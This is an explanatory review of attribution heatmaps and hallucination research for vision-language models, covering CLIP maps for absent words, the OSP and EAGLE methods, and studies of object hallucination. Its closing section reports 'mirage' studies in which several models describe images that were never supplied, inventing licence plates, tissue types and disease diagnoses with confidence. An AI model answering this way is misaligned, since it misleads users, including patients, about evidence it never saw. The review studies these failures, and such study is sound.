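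For an X-ray, the equivalent would be to replace "is anything wrong?" with a list of findings and where each could appear. The list makes an incomplete search easier to notice, but it doesn't guarantee that the model does the checks. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations in the notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

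### What would have changed the answer

An explanation of the answer "no lung nodule" should specify what the model searched for, which parts of the lungs the answer covers, and what change to the X-ray would have produced a "yes". The third can be used to measure the first two.

The experiment reverses occlusion by adding a realistic nodule to the image at one position after another and asking the model the same question each time. The positions where the answer changes to "yes" map the area the model effectively searched. If the answer stays "no" with a nodule behind the heart, the original "no" did not cover that area, even if a heatmap was bright there. Shrinking the nodule until the answer returns to "no" shows the smallest nodule the model can detect.

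Other edits show what the model's answer depends on. Adding a rib fracture should leave "no lung nodule" unchanged, and so should adding a meaningless patch of the same size, like the random patches in the ImageNet experiment. If either edit also changes the answer to "yes", the model may be responding to anything unusual.

The added nodule has to look real, or the model may react to the editing. Xiong and colleagues have digitally removed findings from X-rays to see whether answers changed, so adding them seems feasible, although a radiologist would need to check the results. Diffuse diseases would be harder to add convincingly than nodules. To test "no significant findings" this way, someone would first have to decide which findings it was supposed to rule out.

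## Maps for an absent object that the user names

When a user asks for a heatmap of an object that isn't in a picture, the map can highlight something else. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) requested maps for "dog", "horse" and "sheep" on a photograph of a horse and a dog. Standard methods highlighted parts of the photograph for all three words.

Bilgiç and colleagues call the "sheep" map an explanation hallucination, meaning a map that highlights regions unrelated to the text the user gave. One could reply that the dog in the picture looks a little like a sheep and did raise the model's score for "sheep". The map would then correctly explain the score and would mislead only someone who took it as evidence that the picture contains a sheep.

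### How CLIP scores a word

Most of the experiments use CLIP, which has two separate networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, and CLIP uses it to score how well the text matches the image. SigLIP, another model in the tests, also compares two embeddings.

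CLIP learns from captioned images by scoring matching pairs higher than mismatched ones. For a picture without sheep, this training only requires "sheep" to score lower than a text that fits better, not to score zero. A user therefore labels a picture by supplying several candidate labels and taking the one with the highest score.

An attribution map explains the score for only one of those texts. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) measures how the score would change if the image network gave each patch more attention. It discards negative values, averages the rest over all layers and applies min-max scaling.

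### Why the "sheep" map contains the "dog" map

Let a be the embedding of "dog" and b the embedding of "sheep", with an angle θ between them, and let V(a) and V(b) be their maps for the same picture. One can split b into a part that points along a and a remainder r at a right angle to it:

b = cos(θ) a + r

V(b) = V(cos(θ) a + r)

V(b) = cos(θ) V(a) + V(r)

The first line follows from geometry, and the second applies the map to both sides. The third assumes that the map is linear in the text embedding, so that adding or scaling embeddings adds or scales their maps. Bilgiç and colleagues call the first term on the right a ghost signal and the whole effect semantic leakage. The ghost signal disappears only if the two embeddings are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. They found no such pair among the 499,500 pairs of ImageNet class names, whose cosines ranged from 0.10 to 1 with a mean of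 0.59.

Suppose the cosine of "dog" and "sheep" is 0.6, and the "dog" map of a four-patch picture is 10, 5, 0, 0. The ghost signal is then 6, 3, 0, 0. If the remainder adds nothing, the ghost signal is the entire "sheep" map, and min-max scaling makes it look identical to the "dog" map.

The remainder could also cancel the ghost. If V(r) is −6, −3, 0, 2, the "sheep" map is 0, 0, 0, 2 and the dog is dark. This is quite possible because r, with a length of 0.8, makes up more of the "sheep" embedding than the part shared with "dog" does. Swapping the words in the derivation also shows that the "dog" map contains 0.6 times the "sheep" map, so the algebra alone does not show which map has contaminated the other.

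Bilgiç and colleagues measured a weak relationship between the cosine and hallucination, although they write that the cosine directly controls it. Across five methods, the correlation between the cosine and the amount of highlighting for an absent word was between 0.18 and 0.35, so the cosine accounts for 3% to 12% of the variation. The relationship may be weak partly because the methods are only roughly linear. For example, LeGrad discards negative values, and another method multiplies its results across layers.

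Some of what "sheep" shares with "dog" is probably not specific to animals. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP's map for an empty string closely resembled the stray bright spots on the maps for real labels. If the maps for all texts are partly the same, "teapot" should also highlight something in the photograph of the horse and the dog. The high average cosine fits this explanation, since most pairs of ImageNet classes are largely unrelated.

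### The test on 4,276 images

Bilgiç and colleagues tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs that come with an outline of the main object. They made two maps for each photograph, one for the object's name and one for a randomly chosen absent class. The overlap scores below compare the bright part of each map with an outline, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Model | Overlap, present object's name | Overlap, absent object's name | AUROC |
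|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | CLIP | 58.66 | 40.88 | 79.62 |
| CheferCAM | CLIP | 48.71 | 44.88 | 77.63 |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | 44.68 | 33.83 | 65.39 |
| AttentionCAM | CLIP | 40.14 | 33.34 | 52.68 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 65.71 | 59.49 | 83.07 |

(CheferCAM and AttentionCAM both combine attention weights with gradients. DAAM uses the attention between words and image regions in Stable Diffusion, an image generator.)

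An absent object has no outline to compare the map with, and the paper doesn't state what the second overlap score uses instead. It must use the outline of the object that is present, because each photograph has only one outline and the paper treats a lower score as better. LeGrad's score of 40.88 therefore means that its map for a wrong word still covers much of the object in the photograph.

Bousselham and colleagues also scored two kinds of attention map that don't use a word on the same photographs, and these reached 40.64 and 43.83. So LeGrad's map for a wrong word finds the main object about as well as a map made without any word. Maps made without a word tend to highlight whatever is prominent in the picture, and the same tendency may explain LeGrad's wrong-word score without any leakage from the right word.

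The AUROC column is harder to interpret than it looks. Bilgiç and colleagues present it as a direct measure of hallucination, with 50 as chance. To calculate it, they put two maps of the same photograph side by side, one for an object in the photograph and one for an absent object. Pixels inside the object on the first map should be bright, and all other pixels on both maps should be dark. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel that should be bright is brighter than a random pixel that should be dark.

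A method that ignores the word and always outlines the main object perfectly would produce identical maps for a present object and an absent one, so nobody could use them to tell the two apart. If the object fills a third of the picture, four fifths of the pixels that should be dark across both maps are dark, and the rest tie with the bright ones. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is still 80 + 10, or 90. A score around 80 can therefore come entirely from finding the object. DAAM has the best AUROC in the table, yet its overlap with the object falls by only six points when the word is wrong.

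Researchers could easily have missed this problem, because common tests use only the names of objects that are in the image. For example, Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on a collection with 5,827 labels, but for each image they used only the classes it depicts.

### Removing what the words share

As a remedy, Bilgiç and colleagues propose Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), which changes the query before the attribution method draws a map. OSP starts from a list of distractors, concepts that might be confused with the target or appear near it. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash writes 40 for each class: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scene, and 10 broader or narrower categories. A filter drops distractors that are too similar to the target, since removing "lamb" from "sheep" might leave very little.

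OSP then finds the distractor whose embedding is most similar to the query and removes the part of the query that points in that distractor's direction. It repeats this for the distractor most similar to what is left, up to a set number of times. The result is at a right angle to every distractor used. OSP scales it back to length 1, and the attribution method uses it in place of the original query.

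Removing "dog" from "sheep" leaves only r, so the ghost signal disappears if the map is linear. But with a cosine of 0.6, this step turns the query by about 37 degrees. That weakens Bilgiç and colleagues' defense of the linear approximation, which relies on OSP changing the query only slightly.

OSP with the Gemini list raised average AUROC across nine combinations of method and model from 70.65 to 75.52. AttentionCAM on CLIP gained the most, rising from 52.68 to 67.73. LeGrad on CLIP gained only one point, and two of the other three kinds of distractor list lowered its score by about two points.

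With OSP, the average overlap score rose from 48.20 to 51.61 for the names of present objects and from 40.12 to 40.27 for the names of absent ones. The gap widened because the maps for the right word improved, while the maps for the wrong word covered the real object about as much as before. Part of the improvement may come from the threshold between bright and dark, which the researchers tuned on 20 images for OSP but appear to have kept fixed for the scores without it.

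### What 200 people saw in the maps

Bilgiç and colleagues also tested whether people could interpret the maps. They chose 50 photographs with at least two different objects and made maps for three words per photograph, two naming objects that were present and one naming an absent object. They used five methods, each with and without OSP, which gave 1,500 maps.

The 200 participants saw 31 maps each, including one attention check. They did not know which word had produced a map. They answered the question "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" by choosing one of the two objects or "None of them", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After learning the correct answer, they rated how well the map helped them understand it, which the paper reports as trust. Accuracy, confidence and trust were all higher with OSP, and the differences were statistically significant.

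These results are encouraging for pictures with several objects, where a map for "horse" should not also highlight the dog. They are less informative about absent objects. The distractor lists in this study contained the two objects in the photograph, so for "sheep" OSP could remove exactly "horse" and "dog", the two wrong answers on the form. The statistical analysis compares methods with and without OSP, but it doesn't separate present words from absent ones.

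The study's scoring also assumes that one side of the dispute is right. When a "sheep" map highlights the dog, the study counts "None of them" as correct. But if the dog raised the score for "sheep", a participant who answered "dog" has read the map correctly.

### Is the "sheep" map faithful?

The best argument for highlighting a dog in the map for "sheep" comes from the derivation. CLIP's score is exactly linear in the text embedding, so the map's three-line derivation also applies to the score. With a cosine of 0.6 between the two text embeddings, the score for "sheep" contains 0.6 times the score for "dog". Unless the remainder cancels this, a dog in the picture raises both scores, and a map that left the dog dark would hide part of what the model computed. By this standard, OSP explains the score of an edited query rather than the score of "sheep".

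Bilgiç and colleagues partly answer this with insertion and deletion tests in which OSP determined the pixel order but CLIP scored the original, unedited word. The gap between the two tests, where larger is better, rose from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and stayed at 6.6 for LeGrad. So OSP doesn't seem to make maps less faithful when the object is present. They report no such test for absent words, the case in dispute.

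The argument for faithfulness also assumes that the dog raised the score for "sheep", and there are reasons to doubt this. Maps made without any word already cover the main object about as well. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from applying Grad-CAM to CLIP's image network with mismatched questions. The map highlighted the edges of structures in a chest X-ray when the question was about a rocket launch, and a cat's fur when the question was about lung opacity. Grad-CAM was barely better than chance at detecting mismatches, although the trial had only 27 samples.

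The dog might even have lowered the score. Moeller and colleagues found that CLIP penalises mismatches between the objects in a caption and those in an image. LeGrad cannot show such a penalty, because it discards negative values before scaling.

Covering the dog and scoring "sheep" again would help to test the map. If the score falls more than it does after covering an equal area of grass, the dog supported "sheep" and the map reflects the score accurately. If the score rises, the map is wrong about the model as well as misleading about the picture. Repeating the test with "teapot" would show whether the effect is specific to "sheep".

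Even a faithful map could do harm, because people are not good at discounting explanations. In *HIVE* (2021), which tested four explanation methods with users, participants generally believed that a model's prediction was correct when they saw an explanation for it. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested people who guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. Faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce their trust, and most participants called the heatmaps reasonable even when they obviously did not focus on faces. Saying that the "sheep" map misleads only people who take it as evidence of a sheep is therefore a weak defence.

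### Explaining "sheep" rather than "dog"

Since CLIP labels a picture by comparing scores, one could explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score. If the map is linear, the map for "sheep rather than dog" is

V(b) − V(a) = (cos(θ) − 1) V(a) + V(r).

With a cosine of 0.6, the ghost signal changes from 0.6 V(a) to −0.4 V(a). In the four-patch example, it goes from 6, 3, 0, 0 to −4, −2, 0, 0, so the dog now counts against "sheep", as expected. Anything that both words share with every other text cancels out. This doesn't affect the choice of label because, as Li and colleagues point out, the shared part doesn't change the ranking of labels within an image.

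*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. It uses integrated gradients to divide the difference between two class scores among concepts and keeps the signs, so a concept can count for one class and against the other. A simpler option is to explain the probability of a label instead of its raw score. The probability depends on the scores of all the candidate labels, so its gradient already includes the comparison. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeated experiments with this approach and obtained good results on further models and methods, but found that some methods first need changes, such as removing the step that discards negative values.

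The user still has to choose the alternative. A map for "sheep rather than bicycle" might rightly highlight the dog again, because a dog is better evidence for a sheep than for a bicycle.

### Whether the object is there at all

All these maps assume that the image contains evidence for the word and show where it is. A separate check could first decide whether the object is present. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) built such a check into *SAM 3*, which outlines whatever a phrase names. SAM 3 gives each candidate region a score, multiplies it by a presence score for the whole image, and keeps only regions where the product is at least 0.5. A region with a score of 0.9 is therefore dropped if the presence score is 0.1. If every region is dropped, the model returns no outline.

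The presence score can mistakenly reject objects that the model is able to locate. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) tested it on photographs of transparent objects. SAM 3 accepted the phrase "glass" for 93% of them and "see-through object" for 1%. Another part of the model, which draws a map before the presence score is applied, located the objects almost equally well for both phrases. Wu and colleagues responded by training a separate presence decision on images verified to lack the named concept.

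Errors in the other direction also occur. Miah and colleagues found that SAM 3-style outlines sometimes appeared on prominent but irrelevant regions, and occasionally on blank images, so an outline does not prove that the object is present. But a presence score can at least be tested against pictures with and without sheep, whereas a min-max-scaled heatmap cannot indicate that there are none.

Multimodal models that answer in text have a related weakness. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, found that these models often treat something named in the prompt as part of the image when it isn't there. They also found that some neurons activated in a distinctive pattern for words with no visual evidence, and they used this pattern to build a detector. A system could run a similar check before drawing a heatmap, so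 that a user who asks about a sheep first learns that the model found no sign of one.

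## When the model itself reports an object that is not there

In the "sheep" example, the user supplied the wrong word. A model can also supply one itself, for instance by mentioning a fork in a caption for a photograph with no fork. Researchers call this object hallucination. In attribute hallucination, the object is in the photograph but the model gets its colour, material or condition wrong.

An attribution method will produce a map for "fork" even when the picture contains no fork. The map can explain the error if something in the picture, such as a shiny knife, led the model to write "fork", but not if the word came from the rest of the sentence.

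### Misreading the picture or completing the sentence

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, a measure still in common use. It searches a caption for 80 kinds of object and their synonyms, and compares them with the objects that people labelled in the photograph or mentioned in their own captions. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and the other gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If two captions mention five objects in total and one of those objects, a fork, is not in the photograph, the first version gives 20% and the second 50%.

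The captioning models of 2018 mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, which were about nine words long. Longer descriptions leave more room for error. In *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote captions of about 100 words, and half of them mentioned an absent object. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 57%.

To find out where the errors came from, Rohrbach and colleagues compared them with the predictions of two simpler models. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning model produced the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl". The captioning model therefore seems to have added "fork"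 because it was a likely next word. Across several variants of one captioning model, errors tended to fit the language model in the variants that hallucinated more and the image model in those that hallucinated less.

This evidence is indirect, because the simpler models only approximate what the captioning model might have done. They can also agree with each other. For example, a surfboard is a likely guess both from a picture of a beach and from the words "a man standing on a beach holding a".

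One invented object can also lead to another. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a model's captions with those it wrote when they prevented it from naming absent objects. The rest of the caption after an invented object differed 47% of the time. For example, a model that invented a cat could then invent a chair as well, in which case the best explanation of "chair" would be the word "cat".

### How EAGLE puts regions in order

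*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* introduced EAGLE, a method for explaining both correct words and hallucinated ones. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. EAGLE then shows the model altered pictures and records the probability of the word in question. For a set S of superpixels, it calculates

F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | S removed).

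The first term measures whether S is sufficient for the word, and the rest measures whether S is necessary. EAGLE explains several words at once by adding their scores.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It finds the single superpixel with the highest F, then the one that raises F most when added to the first, and continues until it has put every superpixel in order. The more F changes when a superpixel is added, the more importance EAGLE assigns to it.

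Combining the two terms helps when two parts of a picture provide the same evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the probability of "dog" is 0.9 if at least one is visible and 0.1 if neither is. Occlusion covers one dog at a time, so the probability stays at 0.9 and both dogs score 0. With EAGLE, F is 0.1 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.2 for an empty set, 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 = 1.0 with the first dog, and 0.9 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.8 with both. Each dog therefore adds 0.8, and a patch of grass adds 0.

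EAGLE's search is slow. With 64 superpixels, it has to score 2,080 sets, and the reported explanations took 3 to 13 minutes each, while TAM took less than 5 seconds. But for objects in captions, the most important point on EAGLE's maps fell inside the object's outline 74% to 78% of the time, compared with 14% to 47% for TAM.

EAGLE also did better than the other methods on insertion and deletion tests, but this is partly to be expected, because its search optimises the same probabilities that those tests measure.

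### A score for how much a word depends on the picture

EAGLE also produces an influence score, which measures how much a word depends on the picture at all. It shows the model the first region in its order, then the first two, and so on. If pᵣ is the word's probability with the first r regions visible, and p_min is the lowest of these probabilities, then

influence = Σ (pᵣ − p_min).

Suppose there are four regions and one word has probabilities of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. The lowest is 0.90, so the score is 0 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. If another word has probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, its score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.0. The second word's probability depends heavily on how much of the picture the model is given, while the first word is about equally likely regardless.

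This formula can miss the effect of the first region, because the sum starts with that region already visible. EAGLE tends to pick a first region that greatly raises the word's probability on its own. If a dog's face is enough to produce the word, the sequence might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, which gives an influence of 0 even if the probability with no region visible is 0.1. Adding the blank picture to the start of the sequence would raise the influence to 3.2.

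The supplement also gives a different formula, which adds up how far each probability falls below the highest one. The first word still scores 0.02, but the second now scores 1.2. The two formulas can rank words differently. A word with the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 scores lower than the second word under the first formula (0.8 versus 2.0) but higher under the supplement's (2.4 versus 1.2).

EAGLE treats a single comparison, with and without the image, as unreliable, so it uses a sequence of pictures instead. A word's probability can rise and then fall as regions appear. For example, the probability of "snowboard" might be 0.5 with a blank picture, 0.9 when a surfboard appears, and 0.5 again when the waves around it appear. Comparing only the first and last values would suggest that the picture doesn't matter.

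The objection is correct, but it applies mainly to a single comparison. By the developers' own standard, a word that doesn't depend on the picture should keep the same probability when the picture changes. Liao and colleagues tested this for spatial words with five kinds of replacement image, which takes only five extra runs per question. Real photographs with different content are the most useful replacements. A ski slope, for instance, might make "snowboard" much more likely even if the beach and the blank picture give it the same probability. Testing several kinds of blank image adds less, because Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) found in *When Visual Signals Mislead* that results from grey, black, white and random-noise images correlated above 0.90.

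EAGLE's sequence has problems of its own. The early pictures show only a few fragments of the original, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that explanations based on masking are sensitive to what fills the gaps. Picking the best of dozens of regions at every step can also make random fluctuations look like a real rise.

It would be sensible to try replacement images first and use the slow search only for words whose scores change. Part of EAGLE's evaluation does something similar, masking the whole image and classing words as "sensitive" if their scores change by more than 0.2.

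### Correcting an answer by removing part of the picture

EAGLE's developers tested it for hallucinations with a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" The original version, POPE, took its answers from the labels of the COCO photographs, and some of those labels are wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the errors, which noticeably changed the ranking of models. It also removed ambiguous questions, leaving 8,185 of the 9,000.

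Some apparent hallucinations are errors in the labels. In *SpecLook* (2026), a system gave 234 quick answers that were wrong under POPE's labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, and 56 were clear errors.

EAGLE's hallucination test used questions that a model had answered incorrectly. If the model had wrongly said "yes", EAGLE mapped how much each image region supported "no". Regions that did little to support "no", or made it less likely, had presumably misled the model. EAGLE removed these regions step by step until the model gave the right answer.

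EAGLE was compared with rival attribution methods on two measures: the average share of regions that had to be removed to correct an answer, and the percentage of errors that could be corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions, or six out of 64. On the second measure, EAGLE more than doubled the best rival's result for all three models.

LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a picture of a surfboard, and EAGLE traced the error to the surfboard. Qwen2.5-VL mistook a reflective surface for a mobile phone. InternVL3.5 instead missed an object that was there, a spoon partly behind a fork, but found it when the fork's head was removed from the image.

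The method can explain an error only if the user already knows that the answer is wrong and what the right answer is. For a yes/no question, knowing that the answer is wrong is enough to know the right one, but a user who suspects an error in "the man is holding a snowboard" may not know what the man is holding. A user who trusts a wrong "yes" has no reason to ask for a map of "no". They would probably ask for a map of "yes", which could make the wrong answer more convincing if it highlighted a long, flat board.

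Finding the error is a separate task. In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) created 155,000 examples with the hallucinated words labelled, and trained a small model to estimate the probability that each word in an answer is hallucinated. The model locates the error in the text, but not in the picture. GPT-4 inserted the hallucinations into correct texts, so they may differ from those that models produce on their own, although some of the wrong answers originally came from models.

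### Would removing something else have worked?

The hallucination test compares EAGLE with other attribution methods, but the paper describes no control with random regions removed. Such a control matters because a yes/no question has only one other answer, and almost any disturbance might produce it. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often changed its answers when parts of an image were masked. Wrong answers may be especially easy to change, since the model may have been unsure to begin with.

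EAGLE's search makes a control more important. Suppose removing a random group of regions has a 5% chance of correcting an answer. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. EAGLE tests far more than 64 groups and selects for a high probability of the right answer. Finding a small group that corrects the answer is therefore weak evidence that this group caused the error.

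In the *AnswerMap* test, greying out random cells rarely changed a correct answer about text in an image, though a hallucinated answer might change more easily.

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows how misleading a poor control can be, though it studies attention heads instead of image regions. Other researchers had selected heads that attend to relevant parts of a picture, then tried to show that these heads matter by comparing them with a single random set.

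In one experiment, Kadir and Sonntag showed Qwen3-VL-8B a grid of four photographs and forced a set of 100 attention heads to attend to one of them. They measured how much more likely the right answer was when the heads attended to the right photograph than when they attended to a wrong one. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across single random sets, so a comparison with only one of them could have led to almost any conclusion.

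A good control can also support a claim. When Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked attention heads' access to the image, two of the selected sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points. None of 250 random sets had as large an effect, and their average effect was close to zero.

An equivalent test for EAGLE would remove many random groups of regions, similar in shape and equal in total area to those it selected, and report how often this corrects the answer. This wouldn't fully account for EAGLE finding its regions by search, so one could also run the search on questions the model answered correctly, looking for regions whose removal makes the answer wrong. If the search creates errors as easily as it corrects them, the successful corrections are weak evidence of why the model hallucinated.

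Editing the surfboard realistically would be more informative than blanking it out. If the board's shape misled the model, replacing it with a rowing boat should correct the answer, while changing its colour probably would not.

### Does the error come from the image or the language prior?

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about what causes hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the visual signal explains attribute hallucinations better than the language prior does, while Guo and colleagues trace object hallucinations to language priors in the model's middle layers.

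Zhang and colleagues asked three models 3,597 questions such as "Is the jacket leather?", where the right answer was always "no". For each question, they calculated

v = logit(yes) − logit(no), with the real image

b = logit(yes) − logit(no), with a grey image

The paper calls v the visual signal and b the language prior. The rank correlation with the model's errors was between 0.76 and 0.84 for v and between 0.07 and 0.18 for b.

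The first result is circular. The model answers "yes" when v is above 0, and "yes" is always wrong here, so v is simply the model's answer expressed as a number. It also includes whatever the language prior contributed. When a label only records which scores lie above a cutoff, its rank correlation with those scores is

√(3p(1 − p)),

where p is the share above the cutoff. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" to 25.5% of the questions. The formula gives √(3 × 0.255 × 0.745) = 0.755, which is exactly the published correlation, and it also reproduces the figures for the other two models. These correlations therefore depend only on how often each model was wrong, not on why.

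A similar problem affects the 278 cases in which a model favoured "yes" with the grey image and "no" with the real one. The paper reports that none was a hallucination, but none could have been, because the model answered "no" with the real image. The difference v − b, which the paper describes as an approximation of the image's contribution, would be a fairer measure of it.

The low correlations for b are not circular, and they count against a simple explanation based on language priors. But the result varies by attribute. Colour words that the model favoured more with a grey image also tended to produce more errors, with a correlation of 0.42, while the correlation for materials was only 0.03.

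The attempts to correct the errors also had different results for colours and materials. Subtracting a multiple of b from v lowered the rate of false "yes" answers about colours by 12 to 17 percentage points. Part of this drop came from answering "yes" less often in general, although accuracy also rose by one to three points. For materials, the same correction changed nothing in two of the three models. Training small additions to the vision encoder, one for each of six difficult words, did help with materials. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this lowered the average rate of false "yes" answers for those words from 38% to 24%, whereas training only the language layers made the results slightly worse. This is the paper's best evidence for a visual cause, but it applies only to materials.

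(Labels matter here too. Of 20 objects that Qwen2.5-VL-3B supposedly mistook for steel, 18 did look metallic.)

Guo and colleagues examined the internal activity of LLaVA-1.5-7B as it answered 50 questions from POPE, 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers used a logit lens to measure how much each part pushed the model towards the right answer.

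| Average push towards the right answer, in logits | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Earlier research found that feed-forward layers store facts, and Guo and colleagues conclude that layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that override the visual evidence. Their measurements don't establish this. By layer 16, attention has already brought in information from the image, so the feed-forward parts could be acting on a visual error, such as a misread surfboard. The same layers also pushed strongly towards the right answer when the model was right. The analysis doesn't include a test with a blank image, which would have helped to distinguish a language prior from a visual error.

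Whenever a model gives a wrong answer, some part of it must favour that answer, so finding such a part is not surprising. Ten errors is also a very small sample, and some may not have been errors, since the labels came from the original POPE.

The proposed remedy is to weaken the feed-forward part of one layer. Weakening layer 18 by 60% raised the average F1 score (which combines missed objects and false alarms) on POPE from 85.97 to 86.31. Weakening layer 17 by 50% lowered it to 85.77. If these layers were the main source of hallucinations, weakening them should have improved the score more.

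The two papers use the same terms for different things:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Wrong colour, material or condition | Wrong answer about whether an object is present |
| Models in the causal analysis | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Wrong answers | About 3,200 | 10 |
| What counts as visual | The answer's score with the real image | The push from attention |
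| What counts as a language prior | The answer's score with a grey image | The push from feed-forward layers, with the real image |

So the findings don't conflict. The surfboard error would have a positive v in the first study and could easily show a feed-forward push towards "yes" in the second, whether the model had misread the board or guessed.

A caption gives the model much more text to continue than a yes/no question does. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 photographs in detail and found 190 words for absent objects in the captions. They then removed the image, kept the caption up to each of these words, and recalculated the scores of all the object names. The highest-scoring absent object averaged 36.4 with the image and 35.2 without it, while the highest-scoring real object averaged 32.0 with the image and 30.3 without it.

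(The paper calls these values probabilities. They are probably logits, because real objects average 24 across every word of the captions, including words like "the", which would be far too high for a percentage.)

The absent object therefore led by 4.4 with the image and 5.0 without it. On average, the image slightly favoured the real objects, but the preceding text was enough to keep the absent object ahead. This result supports the language-prior explanation for captions better than either of the other papers supports its own general claim. But the preceding text partly came from the image, so the image may still have caused the error indirectly. The averages could also hide individual cases in which the model misread something.

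### Which errors have a region to show

The clearest case of a hallucination that can be traced to a region of the image is a surfboard reported as a snowboard. Although the picture contains no snowboard, a map for "snowboard" that highlights the surfboard can correctly identify the cause of the error. If it does, replacing the surfboard should correct the answer, but replacing something else of the same size should not.

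The region a map should highlight can also lie outside the object being described. Park and colleagues describe a model that is given an image of a lemon and an eggplant and labels the lemon purple. A map for "purple" should highlight the eggplant, even though the sentence is about the lemon. Recolouring the eggplant would test whether "purple" came from it.

Some errors are caused by visual evidence spread across the image rather than confined to one region. If a model reports a surfboard on an empty beach, the sand, the waves and the sky may each be enough to produce the error. Covering any one of them would then change little, but replacing the beach with a city street should remove the error. A faithful heatmap would be diffuse, and it would need a scale so that readers could distinguish it from a map of weak values rescaled to full brightness.

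If a word stays just as likely when the original photograph is replaced with a range of unrelated ones and the preceding text is kept the same, there is no region to show for that step, so the map should be blank and the explanation should point to the text. To test this for the invented fork, one could keep the picture of the plate and change the beginning of the caption. If "fork" is likely after "A plate of food with broccoli and a" but not after "The picture shows a", the earlier words are probably responsible. Some of those words may have regions of their own. "Broccoli" should lead back to the broccoli in the picture, which would make the broccoli an indirect cause of the word "fork".

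## Descriptions of an image that was never supplied

Besides inventing objects in real photographs, multimodal models also describe images they never received. When asked for the number on a licence plate with no image attached, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. The same thing can happen when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment, and the user can't tell from the answer that the image was missing.

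### What counts as a mirage

The licence plate example comes from *Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). They define a mirage as an answer that describes a visual input that doesn't exist, without showing uncertainty or admitting that the image is an assumption. In a hallucination, by their definition, the model adds unsupported details to an otherwise real task. The fork is a hallucination because there is a photograph to describe, whereas the licence plate is a mirage because the answer depends entirely on an image that doesn't exist.

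A model's answer about an image it never received can still be correct. If the question is whether a missing chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, "no" will be true of most patients.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that were not supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as medical scans, handwriting, circuit diagrams and satellite views. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

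Instructing models to base their statements on the visual evidence made mirages more common, and most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Evaluators often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. In the companies' own chat apps, the models detected the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed most of this advantage.

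The scoring method may have slightly inflated the mirage rate. GPT-5 judged the answers, checking only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. It counted every other answer as a mirage, including any that gave general information without describing a picture. The phenomenon is still real, since the published examples do describe pictures.

### Invented diseases

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a skin mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

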